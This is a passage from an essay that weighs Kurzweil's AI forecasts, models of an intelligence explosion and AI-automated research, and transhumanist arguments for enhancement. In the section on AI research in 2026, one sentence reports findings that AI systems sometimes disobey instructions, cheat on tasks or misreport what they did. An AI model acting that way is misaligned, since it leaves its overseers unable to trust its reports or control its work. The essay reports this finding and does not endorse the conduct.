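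Armstrong and his co-authors consider 42% impressive for predictions that were often quite specific. They think it supports Kurzweil's model of exponential trends in computing. But they also conclude from his self-assessment that he makes poor use of feedback, and they advise paying more attention to the model than to his judgement. The advice is sensible, but it doesn't settle the 2029 date, which depends on his judgement as well as on the price of computing.

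### Software, hardware and biology

One reader of *Assessing Kurzweil* thought Kurzweil had overestimated how much hardware and biology would change but had done much better on software. The reader cited speech recognition, glasses that caption a conversation in real time, and translation apps for everyday talk, all predicted for 2019. These had arrived only in the preceding few years, and the reader thought nobody could have predicted them in 1999 just by extrapolating from the translation and speech programs of the time. Carbon nanotube chips, which Kurzweil also expected by 2019, were far from being ready for sale.

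This is one reader's impression, because none of the scoring exercises reported results by subject, but the examples fit it fairly well. On hardware, Kurzweil claimed that three-dimensional chips were already common in 2009, but IEEE Spectrum cites a projection from a 2008 market survey that they would reach only about 6% of the semiconductor market outside memory by 2015. In biology, he had high hopes for drugs that starve tumours of their blood supply. He formally predicted only that they would help to reduce cancer, but in a playful chapter of the same book, a character from the future tells him that bioengineered treatments, above all these drugs, have eliminated most forms of cancer as a major killer.

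The software predictions also often gave dates that were too early. Kurzweil expected telephones that translate speech to be in common use by 2009, and he defended the prediction by citing apps released in the last months of that year. Such software predictions were early by years, whereas the nanotube computer has not arrived.

Hardware is a surprising weak point for Kurzweil, because the price of computing is his best evidence. This may be because a price trend shows how much computing people can buy, but not what the machines will be made of or where people will wear them. He was better at predicting what computers would be able to do than how engineers would make them do it. For example, he said that neural networks and genetic algorithms (programs that improve by imitating natural selection) would both be in wide use by 2019, and he was right about neural networks. This pattern makes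 his 2029 forecast more credible, because that forecast is mainly about what machines will be able to do.

### The bet on the Turing test

In his 2005 book, quoted in AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, Kurzweil expected computers to pass the Turing test by the end of the 2020s. In this test, proposed by the mathematician Alan Turing in 1950, judges hold typed conversations with people and a computer and try to identify the computer. Kurzweil had already bet $20,000 on this prediction in 2002 against Mitchell Kapor, a software entrepreneur who doubts that a machine can fake a lifetime of human experience. The winner's chosen charity will get the money.

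Turing left many details open, so Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, set out rules. Three judges each spend two hours in text chat with each of four candidates, one computer and three people. The computer must then meet two conditions:

- At least two of the three judges must decide that it is human.
- When the judges rank the candidates from least to most human, the computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the three people.

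Kurzweil wins if a computer does both before the end of 2029. He has not tried to claim an early win by accepting an easier test. When the organisers of another Turing test announced in 2014 that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed, Kurzweil found it lacking and posted a transcript of his own conversation with it. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), he expected a long period of dubious claims before a real success.

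*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, a 2025 paper by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, reported a much better result. Each judge chatted with a person and an AI system at the same time for five minutes, then said which was the person. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to adopt a humanlike persona, judges picked it as the human 73% of the time. This is strong evidence that a machine can pass for a person in a short chat. It would not win Kurzweil his bet, because the two hours allowed in the bet give a skilled judge far more time to find a contradiction or a gap in an invented life story.

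### Where AI stands against the 2029 date

In a 2024 interview with the *Guardian*, Kurzweil described human-level intelligence as AI that matches the most skilled people in a particular field, so his standard is now higher than good conversation. He expected AI to meet it in most respects by 2029, but allowed a few more years for skills such as writing Oscar-winning screenplays.

By that standard, AI had advanced considerably by autumn 2026, most clearly in mathematics. In July 2025, the best system scored about 5% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version of that tier fourteen months later.

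The evidence on longer tasks is less complete. The evaluation organisation METR estimates the length of task at which an AI system fails half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) puts Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, about the limit of what METR's tasks can reliably measure. That is two working days, but a professional who failed half of their assignments would not be considered highly skilled.

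GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that people can always solve, depends on the software around the model. The ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports a score of 62.7% with the standard software the foundation uses to compare models, and 99.9% with software that includes OpenAI's own tools for managing the model's working context.

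These results make 2029 look far more reasonable than it did in 2010, when, as Rennie reported, researchers objected that nobody knew how to build such a machine. They also show that AI is clearly not running as late as virtual reality and nanotube chips, which counts against applying one simple correction to all of Kurzweil's dates. Some readers of his record suggest that he is right about what will happen but ten years early, or that events take twice as long as he expects. For his 1999 forecast of 2029, the first rule gives 2039 and the second 2059.

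### What other forecasters expect

Most experts still expect AGI later than Kurzweil does. In June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute published *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, based on a survey of its expert panel that spring. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming AGI arrives by then, the median date was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. On Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, the medians in July 2026 were August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the first general AI system.

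Part of the disagreement is about definitions. The institute's definition requires AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, so a single occupation that is hard to automate could delay the date by years. Kurzweil's definition permits exceptions. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Kurzweil's date falls between the two Metaculus medians, so he is no longer an outlier among hobbyist forecasters, though he is still an outlier among experts.

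The record of such forecasts is a reason to be cautious about all of these dates. In *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Armstrong and Sotala examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive and found that 34 of them put it 16 to 25 years ahead. The 15 predictions that had already failed followed much the same pattern. Kurzweil, however, has not kept moving his date to stay twenty years ahead. His date was 27 years away when he made the bet and is now about three years away.

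Armstrong and Sotala also mistakenly reported that experts and non-experts made nearly identical predictions. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced the mistake to a spreadsheet column that recorded how each prediction was reached. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently thought it recorded whether the predictor was an expert. Kurzweil appeared in both groups. When Armstrong sorted the predictions again by profession, 54% of those from AGI researchers fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% of those from other AI researchers. People who choose to work on AGI probably do so partly because they think it is close, so their optimism is weak evidence that AGI is close.

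### The Maes–Garreau claim

Some critics suspect that wishful thinking explains the dates. Kurzweil was born in 1948, so he will be 81 in 2029 and 97 in 2045, and he hopes that medicine will keep him alive until technology can do so indefinitely. In the early 1990s, Pattie Maes, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, collected her colleagues' public predictions of when people would be able to upload their minds to computers, and compared each date with the year in which the predictor would turn seventy. By one colleague's account, the years matched in every case.

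Maes did not keep her data. Kevin Kelly named the idea after her and the journalist Joel Garreau in *The Maes-Garreau Point* (2007). He gathered predictions of the singularity and found that half fell within the predictor's lifetime, but he assumed that everyone would live to 100. A forty-year-old could therefore name any date in the next sixty years and seem to confirm the idea.

Armstrong and Sotala tested the claim that people expect AI just in time to save them. They could estimate when the predictor was likely to die for 55 predictions, and only 12 of the predicted dates (22%) fell within five years of the estimated death. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* used another method on an updated version of the same dataset. If people expected AI towards the end of their own lives, older predictors should expect it much sooner than younger ones, but the correlation between age and predicted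 waiting time was practically zero (−0.017).

So the larger dataset does not support the claim for human-level AI. AI Impacts notes that the claim might still be true of uploading or the singularity, which would save the predictor's life more directly than a machine that only matches people. If so, this suspicion applies more to Kurzweil's date of 2045 for the singularity than to his date of 2029 for human-level AI.

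## The intelligence explosion

Kurzweil allows sixteen years between human-level AI and the singularity. I. J. Good's 1965 paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gives a reason to expect a much shorter gap, because AI that matches people at every intellectual task also matches them at designing AI. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person at all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design better machines than people can, and they could design better ones again. Good wrote that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

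The argument takes up a few lines of a nearly sixty-page paper, most of which is about memory and how networks of neurons might represent meaning. Good thought that humanity's survival depended on building such a machine early. He also called it the last invention people would need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

"Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine" (I. J. Good, 1965) argued that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and that there would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion." "Unquestionably" was too strong, because the gains could shrink with each machine. Suppose the first machine has an intelligence of 1, the next 1.5 and the next 1.75, with each gain half the size of the one before. Every machine designs a better one, but their intelligence never reaches 2.

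### Chalmers's premises

The philosopher David Chalmers turned Good's few lines into an explicit argument. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as people and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human. "AI++" is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. His premises are:

1. There will be AI before long, unless something prevents it.
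2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after, unless something prevents it.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after, unless something prevents it.

It follows that there will be AI++ before too long, unless something prevents it. Chalmers allows centuries for "before long" and decades for "soon after," and he counts a war, a disaster or a decision not to build the machines as prevention.

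He supports the first premise by pointing out that the brain is a physical system produced by blind evolution, so engineers should eventually be able to copy it or find another route to the same abilities. The second premise requires a method of producing intelligence that engineers can keep improving. Having children produces human-level intelligence, but nobody can adjust the process to produce much more than that. Engineers can, however, keep writing better programs and training them for longer.

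The third premise needs a further assumption, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis. It holds that gains in intelligence bring proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent systems. If a system 10% more intelligent than its designer can always design one 10% more intelligent than itself, the fiftieth generation will be more than a hundred times as intelligent as the original designer. The thesis does not hold for the shrinking series above.

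Chalmers's evidence for the proportionality thesis is that small differences between people seem to make large differences to what they design. Alan Turing's brain was much like anyone else's, but he worked out the principles of the computer. This example shows that a little extra intelligence can matter a lot when there is an important idea to discover, but not that there will be such ideas at every level of intelligence. Chalmers thought that denying proportionality was the most promising way to resist his argument. When he replied to 26 commentaries on the paper, he was mildly disappointed that none of them had concentrated on it.

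In Good's argument, machines design machines, and people may contribute nothing after the first one. Kurzweil instead expects people to add computing to their own minds along a smooth curve, so that humans take part in every stage. An intelligence explosion could also happen on existing chips, through better programs alone, so its date cannot be predicted from the price of computing, and it might not follow a smooth curve.

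### A simple model

Chalmers's premises leave open how long each generation takes. Economists usually assume that the rate of progress rises with the amount of research and falls as the easy discoveries run out. Suppose that AI systems do all AI research, and let S stand both for their capability and for the amount of research they can do. Then

growth rate of S = aS^(λ − β)

Here a is a constant that sets the starting speed. λ is the return to research effort. If λ = 1, doubling research doubles progress, but λ is lower if researchers duplicate one another's work. β is the rate at which ideas get harder to find. The outcome depends on r = λ/β. If r exceeds 1, every gain in S speeds up the next, and if r is below 1, growth slows.

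Each doubling of S multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ − β), so the length of each later doubling can be calculated from the first. The table assumes that λ = 1 and that the first doubling takes 12 months.

| | r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **β = 0.8** | 1.25 | 0.87 times as long | 3.4 months | 70 months |
| **β = 1** | 1 | equally long | 12 months | 120 months |
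| **β = 1.25** | 0.8 | 1.19 times as long | 57 months | 295 months |

In the first row, the times form a shrinking series whose sum is 12/(1 − 0.87), or about 93 months before rounding. The model fits infinitely many doublings into less than eight years, which is physically impossible. In practice, r > 1 means that growth accelerates until something outside the model stops it, and the model cannot predict how large S will be by then. The middle row corresponds to Kurzweil's ordinary exponential. In the bottom row, capability still rises a thousandfold, but over 25 years instead of the first row's six.

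Researchers can estimate r before machines do all the research. As long as people do it, steady progress requires a growing research effort, and r is the number of times the technology doubles each time that effort doubles.

### Do ideas get harder to find too quickly?

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that the hypothesis "rests on scientifically implausible growth assumptions". He disputes the claim that self-improving systems will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. The word "quickly" makes this claim stronger than Chalmers's conclusion. Thorstad thinks such an extraordinary claim needs strong evidence, and that the evidence from other technologies counts against it because discoveries get harder, the slowest part of a process holds back the rest, and physical resources run out.

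The best-known evidence on the first point is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors. It found that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s, and that research productivity had also fallen in farming and medicine.

This shows that β is above zero, but an explosion is impossible in the model only if β is larger than λ. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about twenty times in the period Bloom's team studied, while research effort doubled just over four times, which makes r roughly five. For American productivity as a whole, r is below 1, because research effort has grown faster than productivity. Growth in the chip industry did not explode despite the high r, because denser chips did not add researchers to the industry. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues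 (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, accept that ideas get harder to find in traditional industries, and ask whether AI closes the loop by also supplying the researchers.

Thorstad also objects that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear improvement in tasks such as chess. The improvement looks linear partly because chess ratings are logarithmic, so each 400-point gain multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten. Whether similar linear gains in research ability would sustain an intelligence explosion depends on how much each gain adds to research output, which chess ratings do not measure.

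The case for an explosion has increasingly focused on software. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes a loop in which AI improves AI software from slower loops in which it designs better chips or helps to produce more of them. A company can use an improved model to help develop the next one almost immediately, but a chip factory takes years to build. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's 2025 Forethought paper, *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, makes the argument in detail and concludes that r for AI software could well be above 1. In a companion paper, Davidson and Thomas Houlden estimate about a 60% chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten.

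Newer estimates support the same conclusion. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill used historical data on three subfields of AI to produce central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) calculate that if r stayed in this range after full automation and nothing else got in the way, AI progress would be ten times faster within about a year and a half. In the first row of the table, the same tenfold increase takes about seven years, so the starting speed matters as well as r.

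The data behind these values are poor. One measure of research effort on language models was the number of papers on language processing, which omits work in other parts of AI that language models later used. The uncertainty ranges extend below 1, so the estimates suggest that an explosion is plausible but do not show that it is likely. They also describe the past, and r will fall if software gets close to the best that a given chip can run.

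### Computing power, experiments and slow tasks

Researchers need computers to test their ideas, and even an unlimited supply of machine researchers would have to share a limited number of chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 10% of its 2024 research computing for the final training of models and 90% for experiments. If better models need proportionally larger experiments, the limited data suggest that software alone cannot produce an explosion. Chan and colleagues concede this, but they note that researchers can already extrapolate from some very small experiments to large models, and might learn to do it better. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how easily extra researchers can make up for a lack of computing power, but their results were inconclusive.

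A related worry is that many improvements work only on large computers. Hans Gundlach and his co-authors found that training methods improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the danger with an extreme case:

C = min(A, T) × T

C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms, and T is the computing power used in training. Better algorithms raise capability until A reaches T, after which capability cannot rise without more computing power. The data do not show that AI development works this way, because companies that expected to own larger computers every year had little reason to look for methods that suited smaller ones, and might have found some if they had looked.

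Tasks that AI cannot do may also slow overall progress. If a company uses half its training computation on each of two processes, and AI makes one of them a million times more efficient, the company needs about half as much computation as before. Further work on that process would save almost nothing. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt. They expect the largest gains where checking results takes few resources, as when engineers make a program run faster, and smaller gains where it takes many, as with a new design for the whole network.

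Training a model often takes three months or more. In the top row of the table, the eleventh doubling takes three months, so later doublings would have to happen faster than companies now train models. Chan and colleagues suggest that developers could keep upgrading one model after its main training, or train more efficiently, but they do not know how much either would help.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) reply to the bottleneck objections in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* They model the whole economy, where progress in one sector helps research in others and extra income pays for more research. In a simulation based on recent AI trends, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere produce a singularity, in the mathematical sense of infinite growth, within six years. Bottlenecks do not prevent it if automation spreads to new tasks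 fast enough. That condition assumes much of what the critics dispute, since they think some tasks will stay hard to automate for a long time.

### Nordhaus's economic tests

William Nordhaus, a Nobel laureate in economics, proposed using economic statistics to test whether a singularity is approaching. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), he reasoned that cheap computing speeds up the whole economy only if it can replace other goods and inputs. If people still need food, housing and nursing, they spend a growing share of their income on whatever has not become cheap, and the slow-growing sectors limit overall growth. If computing can replace workers and other inputs, productivity growth should accelerate, and a rising share of income should go to the owners of capital. Most of his tests were negative, and he concluded that a singularity was not near.

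These tests are good at detecting a transformed economy, but they would give little warning of an intelligence explosion inside AI companies. Nordhaus's data also end before AI could do much research. Cunningham and colleagues separate the narrow abilities that improve AI from the broad ones that raise economic output, and show that the narrow abilities can accelerate without the broad ones. They think this is the more likely course in the near term. Software and mathematics might advance quickly while medicine, which depends on slow patient trials, continued at close to its usual speed.

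### AI doing AI research in 2026

By 2026 AI systems were writing most of the code at the companies that build them. According to Chan and colleagues, the AI-written share of Anthropic's approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. A more demanding measure is the share of the company's AI research that its Claude models lead with only high-level human supervision. Anthropic put this at 1% in March 2026 and 26% in August. It used its own models to rate the work, so the level is uncertain, but only a very large rating error could explain the whole rise.

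Anthropic also reported in September that it had found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress. The two findings are compatible, because if AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the remaining 74% at their old speed, a project would take 74% as long and progress would be about 1.35 times as fast. This estimate omits Claude's help with work that people lead, which would raise the figure, and the time people spend checking Claude's work, which would lower it.

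Cunningham and colleagues estimated how close the loop is to sustaining itself. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and they assume that r is about 1 because research inputs and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year. They estimate that doubling algorithmic efficiency raises a model's score by about 4.5 points. For growth to accelerate without more people or computers, those 4.5 points must more than double research effort, an increase of roughly 15% per point.

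They then compared this threshold with reported productivity gains. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude makes them four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues consider that figure very likely too high, but even a fourfold gain over 16 points is only 9% per point, below the 15% threshold.

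Their conclusion depends on both inputs. If r is between 1.2 and 1.9, as Ho and Whitfill estimate, the threshold drops to between 8% and 13%, and 9% might be enough. But technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times, which would be 2% to 4% per point, too little to meet either the original threshold or the lower one. The 9% is also an average. If the whole fourfold gain came with the latest eight points, each of those points added about 19%. The calculation is therefore better evidence that the loop was not self-sustaining over the whole period than that it is far from becoming so. Cunningham and colleagues also say that the returns seem to be rising.

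Chan's co-authors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic, and the neural network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They also conclude that productivity gains have not reached the threshold, but think newer systems are probably approaching it. They calculate that once AI matches expert researchers at today's running costs, one leading company's computers could do the work of at least millions of top researchers, whereas such companies now employ thousands. They also report that AI systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks or misreport what they did, and that GPT-6 cannot complete some debugging tasks that OpenAI's experienced researchers can.

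In a test of choosing which experiment to try next, Claude models from 2025 did better than human researchers half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026. This kind of judgement was expected to be among the last things machines would learn, so the results weaken the objection that the need for research taste will delay the automation of research. However, choosing the next step in an existing project is easier than deciding which project to start.

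Sceptics see no sign of the acceleration. The futurist Ramez Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, interprets OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. Flat results are evidence against an explosion that is well under way, but weaker evidence against one that is beginning. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a model to show that improvements can start to compound before any acceleration is visible, and that progress can be rapid without compounding, for example because companies spend more.

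Outsiders have had trouble checking the companies' claims. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on AI research and found its conclusion inadequately supported. METR objected to the small sample and the wording of a staff survey, and said that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI might speed up research before automating all of it. METR later spent three months inside the company. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, cites METR's November assessment as evidence that AI is already dramatically speeding up progress at the frontier.

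In the same weeks, Anthropic amended the filing for its public share offering to warn that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #193*. Companies have legal reasons to mention every serious possibility in such a filing, so the warning is weaker evidence than a measurement, but Anthropic had added it only recently. According to the blog post *2027*, OpenAI rated its GPT-6.2 Astra model "High" for AI self-improvement on 17 November. In OpenAI's 2025 framework, that level is roughly equivalent to giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, which is well short of a system that improves itself without people.

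Several forecasters have moved their dates earlier. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers for his podcast, now expects superintelligence by 2030, though earlier in 2026 he would have said it was most of a decade away. The AI Futures Project thinks the explosion looks likely in 2027 after all, judging by the title of its November update, which is listed in the references of *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026). These forecasters rely on many of the same company figures and growth models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent forecasters would be.

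## What transhumanists claim, and the ethical objections

Transhumanists argue that it is acceptable to want abilities beyond human limits, and that people often should want them. The forecasts in the earlier sections do not show that people should. Much of the debate has been about medicine and genetics.

### From Huxley to the Declaration

In *Transhumanism*, the British biologist Julian Huxley (1957) proposed the term for the belief that the human species can transcend itself as a whole, and not only through a few exceptional people. He wrote that it was as if someone had made humanity the managing director of evolution without asking whether it wanted the job. He called human life so far "a wretched makeshift, rooted in ignorance". His remedies were modest by later standards: better education, more beautiful towns, limits on population growth and techniques of spiritual development. He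 expected humans to remain human. Huxley was also a eugenicist, which critics hold against the movement. *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (Bostrom, 2005) quotes his definition second-hand and dates it thirty years too early.

The Iranian-American futurist F. M. Esfandiary, who renamed himself FM-2030, used "transhuman" to mean a person on the way to posthumanity. In a 1989 book he listed signs of being transhuman, including artificial limbs, plastic surgery, constant travel, in vitro fertilisation and a rejection of traditional family values. Bostrom notes in his history that FM-2030 never properly explained what plastic surgery has to do with posthumanity. FM-2030's followers called themselves UpWingers. In *Up/Down Politics and Techno-Human Relations*, Thomas traces a present-day "up wing" politics, which promises to overcome all natural constraints, to early forms of transhumanism.

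Max More, then a philosophy student in California, turned transhumanism into a doctrine. In 1988 he and Tom Morrow started the magazine *Extropy*, whose title they meant as the opposite of entropy, or disorder. More's *The Philosophy of Transhumanism* dates his first definition of the term "transhumanism" to 1990, when he applied it to philosophies of life that seek to continue the evolution of intelligent life beyond its human form through science and technology. *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0* (Hughes, 2002) lists the five "extropian principles" More had settled on by the early 1990s: boundless expansion, self-transformation, dynamic optimism, intelligent technology and spontaneous order. The last principle meant that free people coordinate better through markets than under a government.

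In 1998 Bostrom and the British philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association, which was meant to be academically respectable and open to people of any politics. *The Transhumanist Declaration* (Baily, Sandberg and colleagues, 1998) set out its principles. An early seven-point version claimed a moral right to extend one's mental and physical capacities, and held that people would do better by embracing new technology than by trying to ban it. The version that the association's successor, Humanity+, adopted in 2009 omits the remark about bans, adds that "not all change is progress", and calls for heavy funding to reduce existential risks. Warnings of extinction therefore appear in the movement's official principles as well as in its opponents' criticism.

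### Libertarians, democrats and singularitarians

The extropians were mostly libertarians, who saw the state as a threat to their plans for transforming themselves. In a survey of their email list in early 2002, 56% of respondents called themselves libertarians or anarchists. By then More had replaced the principle of "spontaneous order" with "open society", which accepts the rule of law, and he denied that extropianism was libertarian.

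James Hughes, who became the association's executive director, wanted a left-wing transhumanism. Hughes (2002) argues in *Democratic Transhumanism 2.0* that governments should test enhancements for safety and pay for everyone to have them. He also thinks only governments can guard against the worst accidents, because no insurance policy covers the destruction of the biosphere. Reason's *Trans-Human Expressway*, a libertarian review of his later book *Citizen Cyborg*, accepts his prediction that biotechnology will divide politics in a new way, but calls the book "wrongheaded".

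Singularitarians expect one event, usually the arrival of superhuman AI, to bring most of the change. They can also hold libertarian or democratic views. Hughes complains that belief in a singularity discourages political work, because the event seems to need no collective effort. But even among the extropians, 21% of those polled in 2002 expected acceleration in every field rather than a single transforming event. The question covered any breakthrough that would radically reshape humanity's future, including a medical one, so the share who doubted a singularity in Vinge's sense was probably higher.

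In his history, Bostrom also reports that transhumanists disagree about the singularity. He points out that their programme could go ahead without superhuman AI, through embryo screening, anti-ageing medicine and drugs that improve memory or mood.

### The argument for enhancement

The case that transhumanists of all three kinds make has three main premises:

1. Ageing, disease and the limits of human memory and intelligence are bad for people.
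2. Whether a change to the body counts as treatment or as enhancement makes no moral difference in itself.
3. Competent adults may alter their own bodies if they do not seriously harm others.

If people have a right to alter their own bodies, and enhancement is not a special case, then safe enhancement is permissible. If ageing and forgetting are also bad for people, enhancement will often be good for them too.

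The current version of Vita-More's *The Transhumanist Manifesto*, which she first wrote in 1983, makes the strongest claim about ageing, calling it a disease. Bostrom's argument for longer lives in *Transhumanist Values* (2003) doesn't depend on that claim. He notes that curing all heart disease and cancer would add only six or seven years to life expectancy, because ageing would soon kill people in some other way. He also asks what Beethoven might have composed if he were still alive and vigorous, but admits that Beethoven might instead have become a rigid old man who talked only about his youth. The example shows only that a much longer life could be very valuable, which Bostrom considers reason enough to find out whether it would be.

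Transhumanists call the right to alter one's own body "morphological freedom". Bostrom defends it partly by arguing that the record of centralised schemes for making better people, such as those of eugenicists and Soviet planners, is a good reason to leave such choices to individuals. But a right over one's own body does not cover parents who alter an embryo, because the embryo's body is not theirs. Transhumanists usually want parents to have that choice too, so they need a further premise about what parents may do for their children.

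### A vaccine and a memory pill

A vaccine changes a healthy body to make it more resistant to a disease. Bostrom counts vaccination as an enhancement, and few people object to it on that ground. An opponent can reply that vaccines keep people healthy without giving them abilities beyond the normal human range. So the example refutes the rule that doctors should never alter healthy bodies, but not a rule against exceeding what healthy people can do. The case for vaccines also doesn't depend on morphological freedom, since parents vaccinate babies who cannot consent.

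To test the stricter rule, suppose a safe pill doubles the number of new names a person can remember after a week. Anna remembers five because she has early dementia. Ben also remembers five, but he is healthy and has always had a poor memory. Clara remembers ten, which is average. The pill would raise Anna and Ben to ten and Clara to twenty.

If doctors may treat only disease, Anna can have the pill but Ben cannot, even though he starts from the same place and would gain as much. Under a rule against exceeding the normal range, both could have it and only Clara could not. If pills were scarce, a health service would have good reason to serve Anna and Ben first, because they need them more. But once there are enough for everyone, their greater need is no reason to refuse Clara.

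It is less clear that the pill would be good for Clara. It might help her learn a language, but it might also keep her memories of old humiliations vivid. If she takes it to win a promotion, her rivals may feel that they have to take it too. These are reasons for Clara to be careful, and perhaps for her employer to set rules, but they do not show that being an enhancement makes the pill wrong.

### The reversal test

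Many people who would let Ben have the pill still think society would be worse off if everyone became more intelligent. They worry about boredom, fiercer competition and better weapons. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, suspect that these people prefer the present level of intelligence partly because it is the present level. This kind of irrational preference is called status quo bias.

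One piece of evidence for the bias comes from electricity customers in California, who chose among six combinations of price and reliability. Among those who had very reliable service, 60.2% chose to keep it, and 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other customers had. Among those with the less reliable service, 58.3% chose to keep it, and 5.8% chose the more reliable one. Some customers may have had good reasons to keep what they had, such as having already bought equipment to cope with power cuts, but it is hard to believe that the two groups' needs differed so much.

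The test is meant to detect this bias in arguments about enhancement. Suppose average intelligence is 100 on a fixed scale and a safe treatment would raise it to 105.

1. A critic says that an average of 105 would be worse for society than 100.
2. Someone asks the critic about an average of 95. The critic thinks that this would be worse too, and would certainly oppose putting lead in the drinking water.
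3. The critic is now committed to thinking that 100 is better than the values on either side of it, which makes it a local optimum.
4. The critic has to explain why society happens to be at such a point. If there is no good explanation, status quo bias becomes a likely one.

A calculation shows why the coincidence is suspicious. Suppose the best average is one of the values 50, 55, 60 and so on up to 150, and society does worse the further its average is from the best one. If 95 is worse than 100, the best average must be 100 or higher, which leaves eleven candidates. If we have no reason to favour any of them, the chance that the best average is 100 is one in eleven, or 9%.

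Critics of enhancement can sometimes explain why a human trait should stay as it is. Bostrom and Ord agree that evolution has probably given people hearts of about the right size for their bodies. They think this reasoning fails for intelligence, because a large brain needed scarce food and made birth dangerous, and both problems are much smaller now. A critic could also point to the difficulty and expense of change, as Americans do when they decline to adopt the metric system. A third possible reason is the risk of unforeseen harm, but the benefits of greater intelligence, including protection against other dangers, may be just as hard to foresee.

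Bostrom and Ord add a second version, the double reversal test, to account for the burden of change. In their thought experiment, a poison in the water supply causes mild brain damage, and people take a permanent gene therapy that exactly offsets it. Years later, the poison disappears.

| | Effect of the poison | Effect of the therapy | Average intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Before the poison** | 0 | 0 | 100 |
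| **Poison and therapy** | −5 | +5 | 100 |
| **After the poison** | 0 | +5 | 105 |

Almost nobody would poison the water again to bring the average back to 100. This seems to imply that 105 is better than 100, and that the therapy would have been worthwhile even without the poison. The example is somewhat loaded, since decent people would refuse to poison a water supply whatever the benefits. In a fairer version, the therapy would be a daily pill, and the question would be whether people should stop taking it once the poison is gone. Most would probably keep taking it, so the conclusion still holds for an increase as small as five points.

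Bostrom and Ord accept that the reversal test doesn't always support change. For example, making everyone four inches taller would bring little benefit, and people would have to replace their clothes and doorways. The test also cannot rebut objections that don't concern an enhancement's consequences, such as the objection that it violates a right. It has little force when a trait helps one person only at another's expense.

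The reversal test is weakest for large changes, as Bostrom and Ord concede in a footnote. A critic who rejects averages of both 95 and 105 has to believe in an unlikely coincidence, but one who rejects both 50 and 1,000 only has to believe that the best average is somewhere in between. So the test supports a drug that modestly improves memory, but it barely supports the million-fold expansion of the mind that Kurzweil predicts.

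### Repugnance and the natural lifespan

Leon Kass, who chaired President George W. Bush's Council on Bioethics, rejects the premise that ageing is simply bad. He thinks that mastery over human nature would erode the meaning people find in the life cycle, sex, eating and work. His council suggested in *Beyond Therapy* that a life with no end in sight might lose some of its worth, but said it would not want to shorten the average lifespan. Bostrom and Ord reply that the council should explain why the present length is right. American life expectancy rose by thirty years in a century, and few people, if any, would want to give up those years. The council has a better case against lives with no foreseeable end, because that would be a very large change.

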